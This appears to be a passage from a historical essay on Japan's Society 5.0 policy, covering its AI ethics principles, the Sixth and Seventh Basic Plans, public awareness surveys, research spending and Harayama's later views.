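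Matsuo had just returned from a conference at Asilomar in California, where leading AI researchers had spent three days discussing technology and ethics. He told the board that many of them were trying to teach machines human values, a problem they called value alignment. A psychologist there had objected that people's behaviour doesn't match the values they profess, so a machine could not learn those values by watching people. This is also a problem for the argument about purposes, since people may not be able to state precisely what they want.

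The assumption that has aged worst is that AI can't act with much independence until it is superintelligent or has purposes of its own. According to *AI White Paper 2.0*, a more recent Japanese policy document, AI is changing from a tool into something that carries out tasks. It plans for itself how to reach goals people have set, uses outside software and databases, checks the results and chooses its next step.

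Hashimoto had warned the board about such systems at its last meeting. He thought an AI that only turned data into a judgement would have a limited effect on society, but he saw danger in building it into a system that acted on its judgements, learned from the results and shared what it learned with other systems over the internet. Such a system might learn far faster than its designers had imagined, and nobody would be able to trace its decisions. He therefore wanted research on how people combine AI techniques into systems, as well as on the techniques themselves.

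Arai thought this was a separate research problem, and that it was unreasonable to expect companies to be responsible for everything their products might later connect to. Harayama replied that people would use AI to help them decide, and that the board was not proposing to leave decisions entirely to it. People would need to find the right balance between its output and their own judgement. She believed the draft already covered Hashimoto's point, but agreed to check the wording.

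The idea of a partnership between people and AI persisted in EAJ (2025), where the Engineering Academy of Japan expected the two to work together in daily life and shape society jointly. Harayama and Matsuo both belonged to the group responsible for the document. The balance Harayama described is easy to picture when a doctor reads an AI's suggested diagnosis before treating a patient, but harder to maintain with an AI agent that takes many steps before anyone looks at its work.

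## What became of Society 5.0 after Harayama's term, 2018 to 2026

Harayama left the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) around spring 2018, five years after joining it full-time. The exact date is uncertain, but in an undated interview from around 2020, she told The Slovenia Times that she had left the government "two years ago". She also said that the goal of Society 5.0 reached well beyond the plan's five years, and that success depended less on the government than on whether society as a whole accepted the idea.

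### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

By the end of 2018, a new expert group chaired by Osamu Sudo, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, was drafting the government-wide AI principles that Harayama's advisory board had not attempted. The resulting *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (Cabinet Office, 2019) starts from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then describes an "AI-Ready Society", which has changed its education, public systems, industry, research and governance enough to benefit from AI. Finally, it sets out seven principles, addressed mainly to lawmakers and officials. The last column of the table below matches each principle to the nearest of the six kinds of issue in the advisory board's matrix.

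| Principle (2019) | Main content | Nearest issue (2016–2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must respect basic rights, and people decide how to use it | Ethical |
| Education and literacy | Everyone can learn about AI, from early childhood to old age | Educational |
| Privacy protection | Uses of personal data must not harm freedom, dignity or equality | Legal |
| Security | Society weighs risks and does not rely on one or a few kinds of AI | Research |
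| Fair competition | No country or company exploits its dominance to collect data unfairly | Economic, loosely |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination, and suitable explanations | Social and ethical |
| Innovation | Cooperation across borders and sectors, and regulatory reform | Research |

The overlap is broad, but most groups discussing AI ethics at the time would have raised similar issues. Fair competition has the weakest precedent, since the board's economic questions were mostly about jobs and insurance. On responsibility, Sudo's group wrote that those who develop, supply and use AI should answer for the consequences "depending on the nature of the problem". A court could not use that wording to decide who was responsible when the warehouse worker's exoskeleton hit a colleague.

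There is less evidence of direct influence. The Cabinet Office traces the principles to an earlier review group on the same subject and does not mention Harayama or her board. However, Arisa Ema and Yutaka Matsuo belonged to both bodies. Ema missed the meeting of 13 December 2018, but according to CSTI's minutes, two members passed on points they had discussed with her. One was that a sentence about the society to be achieved "by using AI" sounded as if AI had to come first. In 2017 Ema had asked Harayama's board to include lifelong learning, and the 2019 principles call for retraining working adults and older people. Someone else may have proposed that passage, but if the board influenced the principles, it most likely did so through Ema.

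Members argued at the December meeting about which definition of human rights to use. The draft referred to rights guaranteed by the Constitution of Japan. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, worried that this would exclude rights recognised later, because the constitution is almost impossible to amend. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor, suggested "the constitution and international norms", which would cover privacy, a right the Japanese constitution does not list. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka preferred to say only "fundamental human rights", because a repressive state can write a repressive constitution. The final text refers to "the Constitution and international standards".

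Sudo insisted that the principles would not be binding. After a newspaper reported that the group wanted to make companies accountable and was considering legislation, he told members that neither he nor the government had such a plan. When a doctor on the group asked whether people could be punished for breaking the principles, Sudo answered that they were ideals and that he hoped others would turn them into guidelines.

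The group also defined AI more broadly than Harayama's board, as "highly complex information systems in general". The board's report had concentrated on existing techniques. Kitano argued that AI usually works as part of a larger system, and that a narrow definition would start pointless arguments about what counts as AI. The broader definition partly addresses the concern Kazuo Hashimoto had raised on Harayama's board about AI built into systems that act.

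### How far the idea spread

Harayama told The Slovenia Times that acceptance was the test of Society 5.0. By that measure, the first results were modest. For its review of the Fifth Plan, the Cabinet Office searched companies' annual securities reports and public bodies' plans for "Society 5.0" or "super smart society", and also searched the company reports for "human-centered society".

| Group | Using the terms | Documents searched |
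|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 48 of 3,665 | Reports from 2016 to July 2019 |
| National research agencies | 6 of 29 | Plans for fiscal 2019 |
| National universities | 4 of 86 | Plans for fiscal 2019 |
| Prefectures | 22 of 47 | General plans and guidelines |
| Largest cities | 9 of 20 | General plans and guidelines |

The Cabinet Office's summary concluded that Japan was entering the "Society 5.0 era", though unevenly. The unevenness is easier to accept than the claim that Japan was entering a new era. In 2018 nearly a quarter of the listed companies mentioned AI or networked devices, so many firms wanted the technologies without needing the concept. Using the term did not always mean much either. Aomori Prefecture's draft plan, for example, only explained that the national government was pursuing Society 5.0.

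In a Cabinet Office survey from October 2021, 23.6% of people in their teens to their sixties had at least heard of Society 5.0, up from 12.9% in 2019. The figure was 41.2% among men in their twenties and 9.6% among women in their sixties, although older people were among those Harayama most wanted to involve. Over the same two years, awareness of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals rose from 26.4% to 87.2%, according to the full survey report, which attributes the rise to companies, schools and television.

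The review also describes real changes in services. In Miyaki, a farming town in Saga Prefecture where too few people are taking over the farms, drones photograph the fields and AI finds the pests. Farmers no longer have to walk round their paddies to check them, and they can spray only the affected spots, which reduces pesticide use without lowering yield. Kawachinagano, near Osaka, had a project to create a transport service for its ageing population using self-driving technology, similar to Harayama's own example.

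It is much harder to show that Society 5.0 caused any of this. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that some towns had set out to solve a local problem and had no stated policy on Society 5.0. It also took some of its cases from a 2013 government white paper, published before the name existed. The Miyaki scheme shows that this kind of service can work, but the town might well have bought the drones without Society 5.0.

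### The Sixth Basic Plan, March 2021

In August 2020, after work on the next plan had begun, the council's expert panel wrote that Japan had been slow to digitalise, which Society 5.0 required, because it lacked a sense of urgency. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* also criticised "digitalization for digitalization's sake", in which organisations had used computers to do their existing work more efficiently and had changed little else.

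The Cabinet adopted the Sixth Plan on 26 March 2021. The plan kept Society 5.0 as the goal but redefined it as a society that is sustainable and resilient against threats and uncertainty, keeps people safe, and lets each person achieve their own kind of well-being. The Cabinet Office presents this as making the earlier definition concrete. The pandemic, broken supply chains, climate change and growing rivalry between states had influenced the new wording.

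The Fifth Plan promised the eighty-year-old woman in the mountain district a car at the right time. Under the Sixth, planners would also have to ask whether she could reach the clinic after an earthquake or during an epidemic, and whether she could still take part in local life. This last question is close to Harayama's own concerns in 2017.

The education ministry's 2022 white paper describes a loop in which sensors and other sources supply data about the physical world, computers use AI to simulate and predict what may happen, and people apply the results in the physical world. Officials could, for example, test several bus routes on a digital copy of a district before changing the real routes. The simulation can compare the routes by cost or waiting time, but someone has to choose which matters more. Sudo's group made the same point in 2019, writing that humans must still answer the question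 "What are we using AI for?"

### Spending, research and the government's explanation

The expert panel's paper of August 2020 also listed missed targets and weaker research among the lessons of the Fifth Plan. It is unclear from this general verdict whether the government reached its spending target of about 26 trillion yen.

The Seventh Basic Plan reports that the government spent 43.6 trillion yen under the Sixth Plan, against a target of 30 trillion, although this includes money placed in funds that will pay for research after 2025. Public and private spending totaled 86.3 trillion yen in the first four years, or under 22 trillion a year. Reaching the target of about 120 trillion would have required almost 34 trillion in the fifth year, and the government expected to fall short.

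More public money did not reverse the decline that had worried the Fifth Plan's drafters. Japan had once ranked fourth in the world for papers in the most-cited 10%, but it averaged thirteenth in 2021–2023. University teachers spent 32.9% of their working time on research in fiscal 2017 and 32.2% in 2022. New doctorates per million people rose only from 120 in 2018 to 123 in 2022.

Links between universities and companies grew, and the number of university start-ups reached a record 5,074 in fiscal 2024. But the joint research that Harayama had called conventional remained small. Japanese companies spent 16.1 trillion yen on research and development in 2023, while universities and similar institutions received about 0.1 trillion yen from companies for joint projects.

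The government's explanation in 2026 was partly cultural, and its view of the problem had moved close to Harayama's. It wrote that universities and industry were compartmentalized, insisted on doing everything themselves, had been late to adapt to digital technology, and still followed the linear model of innovation, whose limits Harayama had pointed out in 2017.

The government also said that university research spending had been roughly flat since 2000 while other major countries had increased theirs. This explanation fits a fall in Japan's relative position. It is also easier to check than compartments and self-reliance, which may be real problems too but could explain almost any disappointing result.

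### The AI plan of 2025 and the Seventh Basic Plan

In January 2025, nine years after the Cabinet adopted Society 5.0, Japan's electronics industry association, JEITA, wrote in its proposals for the Seventh Plan that putting new technology to use for Society 5.0 was only now about to begin in earnest. It wanted Japanese companies to control the platforms that such a society would run on.

The government's next major statement on AI concentrated on catching up. Parliament passed an AI law in 2025, and on 23 December the Cabinet adopted Japan's first basic plan for AI. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reports that the government admitted Japan was behind even some smaller economies in developing AI, and that the gap was widening. The government promised to "create reliable AI", to balance innovation against risk, and to make Japan the best place to develop and use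 AI. Reliability overlaps with the 2019 principles on security and accountability, but a reliable system can still serve a purpose that people would reject.

The Seventh Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026 for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, treats Society 5.0 as background. The government writes that it chose its new goal with Society 5.0 "in mind". The goal has two parts. The first is a prosperous and secure society, in which advances in fields such as AI produce steady growth, growth pays for more science, and the state protects national security. The second is a society in which everyone can take part and pursue their own well-being. Neither part includes the word "human-centered", and the council's official summary gives both without mentioning Society 5.0.

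OECD's *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026) describes the same shift from Society 5.0 as a social vision to research strength, economic growth and economic security. At the council meeting that approved the plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called it a strategy to make science and innovation "a growth driver", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026). The new plan puts growth before welfare, an order Harayama had left open, on the grounds that a strong economy makes it possible to solve social problems.

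The larger break with Harayama's term is over security. Ema had raised dual use with Harayama's board as an ethical problem. In 2026 the government called better dual-use technology "essential from the viewpoint of security and economic growth", according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). The government also named AI and semiconductors as technologies to develop at home and keep from leaking abroad.

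The Seventh Plan keeps some of the older thinking. It calls for work on ethical, legal and social implications and for two-way discussion between scientists and the public, and it supports citizen participation in research. But it also describes the public's "correct, deep understanding" and backing as necessary for pursuing the policy forcefully, which gives citizens a smaller role than the "empowerment" Harayama called for.

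The planners also raised the spending targets, to 60 trillion yen for the government and 180 trillion for public and private spending combined. The government increase is smaller than it looks, because only 45 trillion yen of the target is counted the earlier way. The rest comes from other funding sources and policy tools.

The name is still in official use. In a July 2026 white paper, MEXT (2026) describes smart cities as places that achieve Society 5.0 ahead of the rest of the country, in a passage about programmes that began before the new plan.

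### Harayama's later statements

Harayama's account changed less than the government's. She repeated her 2017 argument to The Slovenia Times: "Not anymore technology first!" She said that Japan had grown rich by making products more complex and cheaper than its rivals', but that people who already lived well wanted social value as much as economic value. She saw the arrival of digital technology as "not just a question of artificial intelligence" but also of how people work, make decisions and deal with one another.

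Her examples had become more concrete. She wanted people to see older people as active members of society, and thought helping them get out safely might lower their risk of dementia. Self-driving cars would help them do this and also create new business. In farming, where the average age was very high, she hoped data on weather, crops and prices would let young people run farms as businesses. She called digital security a "never-ending story" because attackers keep finding ways round each new defence.

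She has also worked for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI.

In 2025 Harayama was one of 22 people, including Sudo, behind the Engineering Academy of Japan's *Research on Social Implementation and Risk Management of Advanced AI*. The group recommended work on making AI more transparent, reliable, general and easy to use, and on laws, education and differing values. It wanted to help Japan recover as a "technology-driven nation" and to improve well-being. These aims give technology and well-being equal weight, whereas Harayama had put people first, but the group chose the wording together, so it does not show that she had changed her mind.
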